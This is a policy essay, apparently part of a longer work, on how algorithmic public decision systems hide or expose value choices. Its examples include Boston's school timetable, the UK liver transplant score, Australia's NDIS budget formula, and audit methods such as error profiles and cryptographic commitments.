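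Being explicit can also make agreement harder. Coyle explains in Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* that politicians can agree on criteria for emergency business loans without settling whether the aim is to save jobs or recover the money. Software that chooses the borrowers requires a specified aim, but Coyle doubts that forcing people to specify one would resolve their conflict.

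Her main example is the algorithm that British officials used to adjust teachers' assessments when the pandemic stopped school exams. To prevent grade inflation, it gave most weight to each school's past results, so it marked down the best pupils at schools that had usually done badly. It exempted small classes, which spared many private schools. The code contained a precise objective, but nobody had stated it publicly beforehand, so outsiders could not object in advance. The government abandoned the results after a few days of uproar.

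Critics of automation also point out that most people cannot read code. Colorado's unlawful rules stayed in its benefits software for years, and five of the seven French lawyers who looked at faulty *Catala* code failed to spot the mistake. But people can object to the main choice behind a program without reading the code, if somebody tells them what that choice was. For example, any patient can understand that the American health score predicted costs rather than illness.

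### Boston's school timetable

In 2017 Boston's school district asked computer scientists to redesign its bus routes and school start times, and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built an optimiser to do it. According to *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), an essay by the law professor Ellen Goodman in The Regulatory Review, the aims included later starts for teenagers, lower costs and a fairer spread of start times. Under the old timetable, 39% of white students started between 8 and 9 a.m., the most desirable slot, which was the most common one only for white students. Under the new timetable, about 54% of each major racial and ethnic group would start then.

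Boston's School Committee approved the policy on 6 December, according to Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018). Families could look up their school in a public list. *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) reports that 84% of the city's 125 schools would get new times. Some younger children would have to start at 7:15 instead of 9:30. More than 8,000 people signed a petition against the plan.

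On 22 December, Boston Public Schools withdrew its plan to change school start times. WHDH's *Boston Public Schools announce they will not change school start times* quotes the superintendent, who said the plan caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules" than officials had intended.

The optimiser made the trade-offs explicit, but mainly to the district. *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes* describes a method that lets school districts explore trade-offs between competing priorities. Goodman reports that the district reached about 10,000 people through 17 public meetings and other outreach, but never properly explained how start times would shift or let families try the model. Newspaper readers could not explore the trade-offs until September 2018, when the *Boston Globe* published an interactive article using MIT's data, according to INFORMS's *Optimized school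 bus routing helps school districts design better policies*.

Joichi Ito, then a professor at MIT, thought people would have judged the new timetable better overall if they had understood its aims. Perhaps some would have, but the opponents included the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People and a civil rights lawyers' group. They argued that poorer households would find it hardest to adjust to new times. Ito's list of the optimiser's aims covers teenagers' sleep, getting young children home before dark, special needs, costs and equity, but not sparing families a large change.

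So within about two weeks, the public had found an important drawback that the plan gave too little weight. This is good evidence that algorithms expose choices. It also shows why officials might prefer vagueness, because the district went back to a less equal timetable that nobody had needed to defend. The district kept the new bus routes, which used 50 fewer buses and saved about $5 million a year.

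### The British liver score

Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that before 2018, British transplant centres received livers by geographical zone, and each centre offered them to its own patients by estimated need. A national scheme then began to rank most patients by a Transplant Benefit Score, their predicted survival with the liver minus their predicted survival without a transplant. According to *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, published in *The Lancet*, the calculation uses seven facts about the donor and 21 about the patient.

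This score counts survival only over five years. AI Snake Oil's *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* observes that one would otherwise expect it to favour young patients, who have more years to gain. The table shows the effect of the five-year limit on two invented patients, treating the predictions as certain.

| Patient | Survival without transplant | Survival with transplant | Lifetime gain | Gain within five years |
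|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 4 years | 40 years | 36 years | 1 year |
| Aged 65 | 1 year | 12 years | 11 years | 4 years |

The older patient gets the liver, although the younger one would gain 25 more years from it. The order would reverse only if the score counted more than 15 years.

The five-year limit removes the advantage of having a long life ahead, so the ranking depends mostly on the model's prediction of how soon each patient will die without a transplant. A 30-year-old who would otherwise die within a month still gains nearly five years, which is close to the highest possible score. TechInformed, citing the BBC, says the patients most likely to die sooner tend to be older. A liver specialist quoted by AI Snake Oil goes further and says patients under 45 cannot score high enough for priority, however ill they are. If the specialist is right, the limit cannot be the whole explanation,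 and the model must also be predicting that very ill young patients will survive for some time.

A limit may be justified, since forecasts over 40 years are much less reliable than forecasts over five. But whoever chose five years also decided that later years would not count.

*Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia, Webb and colleagues, 2024) found that the scheme had redirected livers from younger to older patients, but had also evened out death rates across ages and reduced short-term deaths on the waiting list. The policy may well be defensible for those reasons. The BBC reported that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. The score did not cause all of that gap, because younger patients already waited longer before 2018, according to agediscrimination.info's *Algorithmic bias age discrimination contributing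 to liver transplant waiting times*.

NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, had published the formula. Yet Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient, learned of the score only by accident, according to a passage from AI Snake Oil reproduced by Super Punch (2024). Her story appeared in the *Financial Times* in November 2023, five years after the scheme began. Patient groups also warned about the bias, so a few people understood the problem.

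Smaller choices are even harder to follow. NHS Blood and Transplant's committee paper *National Liver Offering Scheme* records that analysts got "unexpected results" when they tried to update the score. They examined the model's baseline year of registration, and in spring 2021 the committee agreed to switch from the earliest year to the most recent group of years. The paper is online, but few patients could tell from it whether the change would move them up or down the list.

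### Published, understandable and noticed

People often use "transparent" to mean three different things. A rule is published if anyone can get hold of it. It is understandable if the people it affects can work out what it does to them. A choice is noticed when someone in a position to object realises it was made.

| Case | Published | Understandable | Noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston timetable | New times at once; interactive trade-offs in 2018 | Times easily, trade-offs less so | Within days |
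| Liver score | Formula, yes | Mostly to specialists | Widely, after about five years |
| British exam grades | Only after the results | Yes, once explained | Within days |
| Italian seat allocation | Yes | Apparently | When a researcher programmed it |

British pupils noticed the effect of their algorithm before they could read it, because they could compare their grades with their teachers' assessments. Boston's parents could compare the new start times with the old ones, but a liver patient cannot see where she would have ranked under a different formula. An agency that wants people to notice its choices should therefore publish comparisons, such as how many patients of each age would get a liver under a five-year limit and under a 15-year one.

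Premise 5 is too broad if it means that code always hides choices. It holds mainly for systems like the liver score, where people have nothing to compare their result with. A housing applicant in Portland who never sees her score is in much the same position.

### Reasons for keeping a formula secret

Agencies sometimes choose to keep a formula secret. New York City does not tell families how its school admissions process combines priority rules with random lottery numbers, and officials cite trade secrecy and the risk that people will game the system. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that courts and regulators should not accept such reasons without scrutiny.

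Cofone and Strandburg begin by treating everyone who builds or uses these systems as an agent of the public. This is the usual view of government bodies. They extend it to private firms that make decisions about jobs, housing, education and credit, because laws against discrimination and similar abuses give those firms duties to the public. The extension is debatable, because someone can obey a law without acting on the public's behalf, as drivers do when they keep to the speed limit. Cofone and Strandburg reply that these firms control decisions about people's rights, and that outsiders cannot see how carefully the firms make them. That is a good reason to regulate the firms even if they are not agents of the public, and the argument about governments and their contractors does not depend on whether they are.

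An agent can gain from secrecy because a cheap proxy saves the builder money while applicants bear the cost of its mistakes. Disclosure would expose the builder to lawsuits and criticism, but most of the benefit would go to other people. The builder therefore has a reason to exaggerate the danger of gaming. Cofone and Strandburg's *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Transparency* (2019) had already asked when that danger outweighs the benefits of openness. They hold that disclosure seriously increases gaming only if

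- the proxy is loose enough to leave room for faking;
- the information concerns something applicants can change;
- changing it is worth the cost to them;
- the change improves their result without making them more deserving.

Applicants cannot change their age, the system's objective or the data used to train it, so an agency can usually publish how it uses them.

Trade secrecy is supposed to encourage innovation by stopping rivals from copying an invention before its developer has recovered the cost. This justification is more plausible for a product that a company sells to many agencies than for custom government software, because a contractor can include the cost of development in the price of custom work.

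The usual limits on trade secrets do not work well for decision software. Rivals may lawfully take a product apart to learn how it works, or invent the same thing independently. But each applicant sees only one of the software's results, and often only the owner has the data, so rivals can do neither. Buyers may also be unable to judge the software's quality even after using it, in which case secrecy can reward a bad product.

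### What a pattern of errors can show

Cofone and Strandburg's proposal centres on the error profile, the mix of wrongful refusals and wrongful grants in each group. Agencies would have to publish it, along with the share of each group that gets a favourable decision. They say this creates no legitimate worry about gaming, because knowing that a system refuses 12% of valid claims doesn't tell anyone which answer to change. That is nearly right, but an agency that discloses that it approves 40% of invalid claims gives people a reason to file one.

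A single error rate can hide large differences between groups. If a system is wrong for 3% of applicants in group A, who make up 78% of the total, and for 35% of those in group B, who make up the other 22%, its overall error rate is about 10%.

If a system makes one kind of error much more often than the other, or if its errors differ greatly between groups, Cofone and Strandburg would presume that the builder's interests had affected the design. The builder would then have to justify the pattern or disclose more. An imbalance is sometimes desirable. Criminal courts would rather free ten guilty people than convict one innocent person, and refusing food stamps to a hungry family is worse than giving them to a family that could manage without. To justify the pattern, the builder would have to show that it fits a preference the public holds.

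Amazon trained its abandoned hiring software on past applications, and the software systematically disadvantaged women. A company with plenty of good applicants may not look for such a pattern, because it loses little when its software rejects qualified women.

How much secrecy Cofone and Strandburg would allow depends on how well the proxy works.

| Proxy | What they infer about the builder | Case for secrecy | What they would disclose |
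|---|---|---|---|
| High quality: few errors of either kind, in any group | Probably no serious conflict of interest | Gaming seldom; trade secrecy sometimes | Usually everything, less in commercial cases |
| Low quality: many errors of both kinds | Probably careless or self-serving, unless a rough cut is enough | Very weak | Nearly everything |
| Moderate, with balanced errors | Either sensible economy or too little effort | Sometimes good | The parts nobody can game, and more to an overseer |
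| Moderate, with lopsided or unequal errors | Conflict of interest suspected | Must be justified | More, in stages, if the explanation fails |

A good proxy is usually hard to fake for the same reason that it is accurate. A charity looking for committed staff could ask for five years of volunteering at ten hours a week, which few people would do just to get a job. A single ten-hour stint is easy to fake, but also weak evidence of commitment. The exceptions are accurate proxies that depend on a coincidence. If only gang members use a certain hideout, visiting it identifies them well until they learn the police are watching and move.

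Cofone and Strandburg's claim that gaming hardly matters for a poor proxy is less convincing. They reason that such a proxy refuses so many deserving people that a refused applicant who changes her answers may well be correcting an error. That depends on how many applicants deserve to succeed. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 do, and the system is wrong about 40% of the deserving and 40% of the undeserving. It refuses 40 deserving people and 540 undeserving ones. If everyone it refused learned to change their answers, there would be more than 13 cases of gaming for each corrected error. But even without gaming, the system approves 360 undeserving people and only 60 deserving ones, so the better remedy is to replace it.

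Moderate proxies are the hardest cases. Cofone and Strandburg concede that keeping such a proxy secret, even though people could game it, is sometimes the best available option because a better proxy would be too difficult or expensive to build.

### Telling different people different things

An agency can publish some information about a system and keep the rest confidential. The public could see the system's aims, data sources, error profile and results by group. Applicants also need enough detail to correct mistakes in their records or become better qualified. Independent auditors, an expert agency or a court could examine the code and weights under a duty of confidentiality. Cofone and Strandburg also suggest disclosing information in stages, with more detail if the first figures look suspicious.

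General descriptions are the least risky thing to publish and often the least useful. A company can truthfully say that it designed its hiring software to be fair without revealing that nearly all its data came from men.

Cofone and Strandburg recognise that anyone who sees a system's details on the public's behalf may have interests of their own. They recommend paying attention to who funds the auditors, and suggest that a group's representatives should perhaps owe it a legal duty of loyalty. Hiding the details from the public also does little to prevent gaming where doctors, insurers or officials do most of it.

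### Innocent errors and unknown ones

Unequal errors can arise even if nobody favoured a group. Suppose software sorts applicants from two groups into an upper and a lower band. The agency approves everyone in the upper band and refuses everyone in the lower one. In both groups, 60% of people in the upper band and 20% of people in the lower band are eligible.

| Of 100 applicants in each group | Group A | Group B |
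|---|---|---|
| Upper band, approved | 80, of whom 48 are eligible | 20, of whom 12 are eligible |
| Lower band, refused | 20, of whom 4 are eligible | 80, of whom 16 are eligible |
| Eligible people wrongly refused | 4 of 52 (8%) | 16 of 28 (57%) |
| Ineligible people wrongly approved | 32 of 48 (67%) | 8 of 72 (11%) |

Each band means the same thing for both groups, and the agency applies the same rule to everyone. Yet eligible people in group B are about seven times as likely to be refused as those in the other group, because fewer people in group B are eligible and the software is bad at identifying the ones who are.

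Cofone and Strandburg cite COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Its overall error rates were similar for Black and white defendants, but it wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants. Some of that gap could come from the same arithmetic, although the recorded reoffending rates may reflect biased arrests. A builder must therefore be able to rebut Cofone and Strandburg's presumption with a calculation like the one above. That calculation would not excuse a builder who could have identified eligible people in the lower band by asking one more question.

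A more basic problem is that agencies often don't know their error rates. A lender sees whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the people it refused would have. Appeals provide only a little of this information. Even if every Medicare Advantage appeal in 2024 was decided correctly, the results show only that at least 9% of all denials were wrong and at least 2% were right, because the other denials weren't appealed.

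Cofone and Strandburg reply that a builder who cannot produce an error profile for an important system has already failed a minimum standard, and that a legal requirement would make builders collect the information. This reply works well where an expert can tell from a case's file whether the decision was right. If reviewers checked 400 refusals chosen at random and found 10% of them wrong, the true error rate for refusals would probably be within three percentage points of that. The reply works less well for housing, because reviewers may disagree about which household has the greatest need.

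An error profile also requires a standard for what counts as an error. If reviewers judge the liver score by five-year survival, the profile shows nothing wrong with giving the liver to the 65-year-old, but the same decision is a serious mistake if they judge it by lifetime survival. Counting how many patients of each age received a liver requires no such standard, and would have revealed the shift towards older patients much sooner. The counts would not show whether the shift was right, because that depends on how many years of a patient's life the score ought to count.

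## Who should set the objective, and by what procedure

Before an analyst builds the model, a legislature, a committee or patients could decide how many years of life a liver score should count. Governments have tried to make choices like this public through public rulemaking, purchasing contracts, surveys and compulsory questionnaires.

### Rulemaking for software

Before an American federal agency adopts a binding rule, it must usually publish a draft and consider the public's comments. Citron proposed in 2008 that agencies automate only policies that had gone through this process. She also wanted them to publish source code, let the public comment on designs through review boards, and test software on scenarios written by independent policy experts. These proposals address premises 2 and 5, because implementers would decide fewer policy questions themselves and outsiders could see more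 of how the systems work.

No general American law classifies software as a government rule, but a court can treat it as one in a particular case. In 2018 an Arkansas judge stopped the state from using a new algorithm to set disabled people's hours of home care because the state had not given the public proper notice of the change.

Talbert would treat a tool as a rule only if

- officials must use it in decisions about benefits, liberty or other protected interests;
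- its design limits the legally permissible reasoning open to them across cases;
- those limits shape the official record that courts review.

An agency with such a tool would disclose the order of the tool's steps, the routes it blocks and the parts that shape the record, but not the source code. The agency would also have to consider public comment before making a major change to the tool.

Talbert's test suits eCAT, which controls how examiners reason, better than it suits scoring systems. When ICE lowered its threshold for high danger, for example, supervisors could still reason as they liked. Talbert exempts threshold changes that do not materially affect outcomes, which implies that those that do should count, but none of his three conditions concerns outcomes. Read strictly, the test would not cover the points and cut-offs that determine who gets a home.

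An agency could close this gap by running the old and new versions on last year's cases and inviting comment if more than, say, 2% of decisions changed. Portland's housing team adjusts its threshold whenever supply changes, so it would need approval for its method of setting the threshold instead of for each new threshold.

Rulemaking can also delay repairs. If a coding error makes an agency refuse 50 eligible people a week, a six-month consultation before the fix means 1,300 wrongful refusals. American law lets agencies skip the notice period for good cause, and a correction that only restores what the law requires needs no public debate. An agency could abuse this exception by calling a policy change a bug fix. Requiring agencies to publish all fixes, with the number of decisions each one changed, would make that harder.

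### What the contract settles

An agency that buys its software may not know which choices it should open to public comment. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, argue that governments make policy when they buy such systems but follow rules designed for buying goods. Those rules promote low prices and fair bidding, and usually only a losing bidder can challenge the result. Nobody has to explain why the system predicts one thing instead of another, or how it balances wrongful refusals against wrongful grants.

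Wisconsin's courts used COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, in sentencing. One defendant, Eric Loomis, challenged this, partly because of how the program might use gender. In 2017 the federal government's lawyers urged the Supreme Court not to take his case, arguing that it was unclear how COMPAS accounted for gender. Mulligan and Bamberger found no sign that Wisconsin had ever considered the question, and concluded that the state left the choice to the vendor.

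Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent records requests to 42 agencies in 23 states about six algorithmic programs. Only Allegheny County supplied its algorithm and details of how it was developed. Most of the agencies had no record of what problem the model was meant to solve or how to measure success. They may have discussed these questions, but without a record, a successor or a court has nothing to check.

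Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to give reasons for important design choices and to use software that exposes its built-in values so that people can contest them. They also want technical experts inside government, and cite two federal teams, 18F and the US Digital Service, as models. In 2025 the Trump administration closed 18F and turned the Digital Service into the home of DOGE.

An agency can secure some of this control through the contract itself.

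| Contract term | What it achieves | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agency owns the specification | It can publish the rules or hire another firm to apply them | The contractor wrote it and nobody at the agency understands it |
| Right to inspect code, weights and tests | It can compare the software with the specification | It has no staff who can do this |
| Approval of changes | The contractor cannot move a cut-off in a routine update | Managers approve long lists of changes unread |
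| Flat fee for each decision | The contractor gains nothing by refusing, unlike WISeR's contractors | The contractor saves money by not reading files |

The first three terms deal with who makes the choices and who can see them, and the flat fee deals with incentives (premise 3).

Two April 2025 memoranda from the White House budget office cover part of this list. The purchasing memorandum, M-25-22, directs federal agencies to protect their rights over data, avoid dependence on one supplier and require notice before a vendor adds new AI features. Requiring notice is weaker than requiring approval, because the agency may be unable to stop the change. For "high-impact" systems, the memorandum on use, M-25-21, requires testing, an impact assessment, human oversight and a way to appeal, though agencies can grant waivers. Neither memorandum requires an agency to publish a system's objective or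 forbids it to pay for refusals.

Another memorandum, M-26-04, followed in December 2025 and requires language models that agencies buy to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The government is openly using procurement to set policy, although somebody still has to decide what counts as neutral.

### Asking the public for weights

The American organ transplant network has gone further than most bodies by asking outsiders how much each aim should count. Its allocation method, continuous distribution, replaces separate tiers and geographical zones with a single score for each patient. The network began with lungs, and in 2020 it invited patients, donor families, professionals and anyone else to compare aims in pairs, for example by judging how much more important medical urgency was than survival after the transplant.

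The technique, known as the analytic hierarchy process, turns such comparisons into weights. Suppose a participant considers urgency twice as important as survival and four times as important as a short journey for the organ, and considers survival three times as important as a short journey. These answers are slightly inconsistent, since two times three is six, not four. One standard solution is to take the geometric mean of each aim's comparisons, including a 1 for its comparison with itself:

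- urgency: (1 × 2 × 4)^(1/3) = 2.00
- survival: (1/2 × 1 × 3)^(1/3) ≈ 1.14
- short journey: (1/4 × 1/3 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.44

Dividing each figure by their total gives weights of about 56%, 32% and 12%.

The network's lung committee treated the survey as advice. It simulated the effects of different weights and then chose a set itself. Since March 2023 a patient's score out of 100 has included up to 25 points for urgency, 25 for expected survival, 25 for access (mostly for children), 15 for biological disadvantages such as a rare tissue match, and 10 for efficient transport.

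This procedure takes the choice of weights away from unseen analysts, but somebody still has to decide whose answers count. The participants were volunteers, not a random sample of patients or citizens. Suppose 90 clinicians give urgency a weight of 60% and 10 patients give it 30%. The average weight is 57% if every person counts equally, but 45% if the two groups count equally.

Besides the weights, the result depends on how many of the available points an analyst decides to give each patient. Soon after the launch, the network found that patients with blood type O were at a disadvantage because they could accept only type O lungs, which patients with other blood types could also accept. In September 2023 the network changed the points for blood type. Although that was a long time for a patient who needs lungs, correcting the problem through a public procedure in about six months was fast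 for a national rule.

Lungs were still the only organ allocated this way at the end of 2025. In 2024, the network delayed its plans for kidneys while it dealt with the growing number of organs that went to people lower down the list. A *New York Times* investigation in February 2025 found that officials had skipped patients in nearly 20% of transplants from deceased donors in 2024. Some skips save an organ that would otherwise go to waste, but weights chosen in public have little effect if staff can ignore the ranking.

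### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires most federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they launch a system that makes or supports administrative decisions about people, and to publish the result. The assessment is a questionnaire whose score places the system in one of four impact levels. From level II upwards, the department must have an expert review the system, and at levels III and IV a human must make the final decision.

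These assessments mainly address visibility. They record choices and attach safeguards, but the department still chooses the objective.

The department also answers the questions about its own system, and its answers determine how closely others will examine it. For example, a raw score of 58% puts a system in level III. If the department earns at least 80% of the points available for precautions, the tool takes 15% off the raw score. The system then falls below 50%, into level II, and a human no longer has to make the final decision. That may be a fair reward for good precautions, but it also gives a department in a hurry a reason to overstate them.

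The evidence on compliance is discouraging. In 2024 a register compiled by Joanna Redden's team at Western University listed 303 uses of automated tools by Canadian public agencies, while federal departments had published fewer than 20 assessments. The gap overstates the number of breaches, because the register includes older tools, tools outside the directive's scope and tools that make no decisions about people. But without a complete official list of the systems that need an assessment, nobody outside government can tell how many assessments are missing.

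### The Australian disability formula

Australia will soon use a formula to set budgets in its National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays out more than A$50 billion a year. Planners currently decide which individual supports to fund. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *New Framework Planning Rules* (2026), a consultation paper, describes the new system. Adults will start moving to it in April 2027, and the transition should end by December 2030.

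An assessor from the agency that runs the scheme will interview each participant using a modified version of I-CAN, the Instrument for the Classification and Assessment of Support Needs. The interview covers 12 areas of life, such as mobility and self-care, and records how often the person needs help and how much. A second questionnaire asks about living arrangements and help from family, and some people will have further assessments, for example if they have epilepsy or need a wheelchair.

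A "budget method" then converts the results into funding for 18 categories of support. Funding for complex home modifications will depend on quotes, behaviour support will have set funding levels, and funding for help at home will depend on the estimated hours and their cost.

#### Who approves it

Under the *National Disability Insurance Scheme Act 2013*, as amended, officials must calculate budgets by the method set out in rules made by the minister. In making those rules, the minister must consider the Act's principles and the scheme's financial sustainability, and must be satisfied that the rules adequately reflect the variety of factors that affect people's needs. A government document released through Right to Know, a freedom of information site, describes the rules as disallowable, which means either house of Parliament can strike them down.

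The minister has other ways to change budgets. A law passed in August 2026 lets the minister set maximum prices, according to NDIS (2026), the scheme's own website. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) adds that the minister can cut funding for certain types of support through an instrument that Parliament will examine. The government plans to use this power to cut funding for community participation and skill-building support. The minister cannot cut funding for help with eating, washing or several other essentials.

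An elected politician will therefore answer for the main choices, which was not true of Colorado's benefits software. But the minister also has a savings target. Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) records that national and state leaders agreed in January to reduce the scheme's annual cost growth to 5–6% or lower. Robodebt also had a savings target, but here the method will be in a published rule that Parliament can reject. Publication makes it easier to see whether the target has influenced the formula, but the minister still has a reason to keep budgets low.

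The assessment tool is harder for a politician to judge. The University of Melbourne and the Centre for Disability Studies are supplying it, and the department describes the methodology as independently validated. Weisenberger (2026) reports in *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?* that an independent researcher disputed this in a Senate submission. The agency will use a modified version, so evidence about the original would not settle the dispute. The best test would be to have two assessors interview the same people separately, then compare the scores and the resulting budgets.

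#### Consultation without the formula

The government held a public consultation from January to March 2026, and 1,518 people and organisations responded. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *NDIS Rules* (2026) acknowledges that the consultation left out the draft rules for the assessment and the budget method. The autism organisation Amaze's *Submission to New Framework Planning consultation* (2026) objected that it was difficult to contribute meaningfully to the design without these rules.

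The second consultation, which ran from August to October, still did not include the calculations. The department promised to provide them later in the year, after more testing, and asked what information would help participants understand how a budget is calculated. That is a useful question, but it does not invite the public to help choose the formula.

Critics often complain that consultation of this kind is staged, and the government's record partly supports them. But the government also postponed the launch from mid-2026 to April 2027 in response to feedback, and promised to publish drafts of all eight rules for comment. It is also sensible to test a formula before publishing it, since early numbers may be wrong. A better test of the government's sincerity is whether the drafts include the actual rates and adjustments, and whether the department changes any of them after receiving comments.

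#### What a participant can appeal

Participants can ask the agency for an internal review of their plan and then go to the Administrative Review Tribunal. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning (from mid-2026)* (2026) explains that reviewers will consider whether the assessment captured the person's needs and whether officials applied the budget method correctly. Reviewers can order a new assessment, which may raise or lower the result. The tribunal must apply the same rules as the agency, so it cannot replace a formula it considers too harsh.

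Suppose the rules provide A$70 an hour for help at home, less 30% for a person who lives with family (both figures are invented). A woman who lives with her parents needs 20 hours a week, but the assessor records 15.

| | Calculation | Yearly budget |
|---|---|---|
| Agency's decision | 15 × 70 × 52 × 0.7 | A$38,220 |
| After a successful appeal | 20 × 70 × 52 × 0.7 | A$50,960 |
| Without the family deduction | 20 × 70 × 52 | A$72,800 |

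The tribunal can restore the A$12,740 she lost through the assessor's mistake. Even if her parents are too frail to help, it can restore the A$21,840 that the deduction costs her only if the rules make an exception. She could ask a court to find the rule itself unlawful, but that is a much harder case.

The August law also allows the agency to automate decisions. In *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) objected that the original bill explicitly let computers make decisions involving discretion or judgement, which they believed had no precedent in Australian law. They also warned that the bill contained hidden limits on appeals. Parliament amended the bill before passing it and required an independent review that will cover appeal rights. That review begins in October 2027, six months after the first participants start to move,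 so it may have few completed appeals to study.

### What approval leaves open

Legislators often have reasons to avoid approving precise rules. In 2024 Australia's Parliament voted to let a method determine disability budgets before the method existed. The Act requires the minister to consider both people's needs and the scheme's finances, but does not specify how much of one to give up for the other. Parliament could reasonably leave the details until after testing. Voting for consistent budgets is also easier than voting for a deduction that will cost identifiable people A$21,840 a year. When the rule reaches Parliament, members can strike out a provision but cannot write in a better number.

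Programmers have to turn even a precise rule into code, and they may get it wrong or face a case that the rule does not cover. Brennan and colleagues cite a 2025 report, subtitled "when the law is changed but the system isn't", in which Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman found that a government department had unlawfully cancelled jobseekers' income support.

Public servants can miss such problems if they think the code is someone else's job. In *Curbing Algorithmic Kafka*, a dissertation on how public bodies design algorithms, Nouws (2026) argues that officials underestimate their influence on design unless they see themselves as designers. Nouws recommends, among other things, a defined role for a system-level designer and a specification that covers both the technology and the people and institutions around it.

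A minister could also approve a set of worked cases along with the formula, as the French tax administration's lawyers did for their tax code. The disability rules could include the budgets for a woman whose parents are too frail to help, a man who skipped part of the interview, and someone whose needs change from week to week. A programmer who meets a case that no example covers would send it back to the minister's department, and the answer would become a new published example.

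## What audits and courts can detect

Worked cases show a programmer what the software should do, but somebody else has to check that it does. In an audit, someone other than a system's builders examines the system against a stated standard. An auditor can read the code, run the software on constructed cases, study the decisions it has made, or review the record of who chose what and why.

### Four ways to examine a system

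Reading the code works best for finding rules that are simple and wrong. A lawyer and a programmer working through Colorado's decision tables together could have found the income limit that made cancer patients lose their insurance. Reading is less reliable when a programmer has something to hide. Programmers have held contests to write code that looks innocent to an expert but secretly miscounts votes or skims money from accounts. When analysts have fitted a model to data, a reader may learn from the code what the model predicts, but can learn little about a particular applicant from thousands of fitted numbers.

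An auditor can invent applicants, change one fact at a time and see whether the result changes. Testing every combination is impractical, because a form with 40 yes-or-no questions allows about a trillion sets of answers. Reading the code first can reduce the number of tests. For example, if the code treats all scores of 9 or more alike, the auditor can test just one of them. But software can behave differently when someone is testing it. Volkswagen's engine software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

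Studying real decisions is the best way to find gaming, since Colombia's program usually calculated scores correctly but from false answers. An auditor would also use real decisions to compile an error profile, but would need many of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between wrongful refusal rates of 20% in one group and 25% in another, an auditor needs about 1,100 eligible people from each group.

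An outcome audit can also miss a badly chosen objective when the software meets it. The American health score predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so an auditor who checked only its cost forecasts would have passed it. The researchers found the problem by comparing the patients' health.

Records such as contracts, emails, bonus terms and rejected designs are the best evidence of motive. But people don't record choices they never noticed making, and outsiders may have to sue for the documents, as they did for WISeR's.

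| Earlier problem | Code | Constructed cases | Outcomes | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's unlawful rules | Yes, with legal help | Yes, if a case covers the rule | Only as a puzzling pattern | Unlikely |
| Treatment of blank answers | Yes | Yes, if a case includes a blank | Unlikely | Only if somebody noticed the choice |
| Health score's use of cost | Yes, if it includes the model's target | No | Only if the auditor measures health | Yes |
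| One-way corrections to the VA script | The corrections, but not the motive | No | A long list, but not the reason | Perhaps |
| False answers in Colombia | No | No | Yes | Sometimes |

### Proving which rule ran

An auditor also needs to know that the software they examine is the software that made the decisions. An agency could show auditors one version and run another, or change a rule after a complaint and produce the new version in court.

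A version record lists each change with its date, author, approver and reason. Programmers already keep part of this record, because common tools for managing code save every version. These tools calculate each version's identifier from its contents and the previous version's identifier, so altering an old version changes every later identifier. However, an agency that controls the only copy could rebuild the whole record.

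A housing agency may want to keep its weights secret but be able to prove later that it did not change them. It can do this with a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope that the agency hands over in advance.

1. The agency combines the file *m* that contains its rule with a long random key *k*. A standard function *H* turns the two into a short string, *c* = *H*(*k*, *m*).
2. The agency publishes *c*, with the date, before it sees any applications. Nobody can work out the rule from the string.
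3. If an applicant sues, the agency gives the judge *k* and *m*, and an expert recalculates the string. If anyone has changed a single weight from 5 to 6, the strings will not match.

The key prevents guessing. Without it, someone who knew everything about the rule except a cut-off between 0 and 100 could calculate all 101 possible strings and see which one matched.

The agency can commit to each application and decision in the same way. It can then use a zero-knowledge proof to show an applicant that the committed rule produced her result, without revealing the rule. If the agency loses the key or refuses to hand it over, a court can assume that the file's contents would have counted against the agency, as courts sometimes do when a party destroys evidence.

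An official can rerun an automated lottery until a friend wins. If each applicant has a 20% chance, this takes five attempts on average. Reading the code would not expose this, because an honest lottery could have produced the same result. The agency should commit to the code and the list of applicants, and then take the random starting number from an event it does not control, such as a public draw of numbered balls.

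A dated series of commitments would have let outsiders see that the scoring in ICE's detention tool changed in January 2014, even if ICE kept the new threshold secret. But commitments show only that an agency fixed its rule in advance and applied it to everyone, and Robodebt's unlawful averaging could have passed that test. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, adds that the causes of bias often lie in society and not in the code. For example, committing in advance to a formula that counts diagnoses does not help households that cannot afford a doctor.

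### Who pays the auditor

Auditors have incentives too. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories must hire an auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

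Under the ordinary system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. When independent engineers measured the same pollutants, they found that 29% of audits had falsely reported readings below the legal limit, many of them only just below it. Under the existing rules, an auditor could already lose its licence for an inaccurate report and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

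The researchers changed four things for a randomly chosen half of the plants:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
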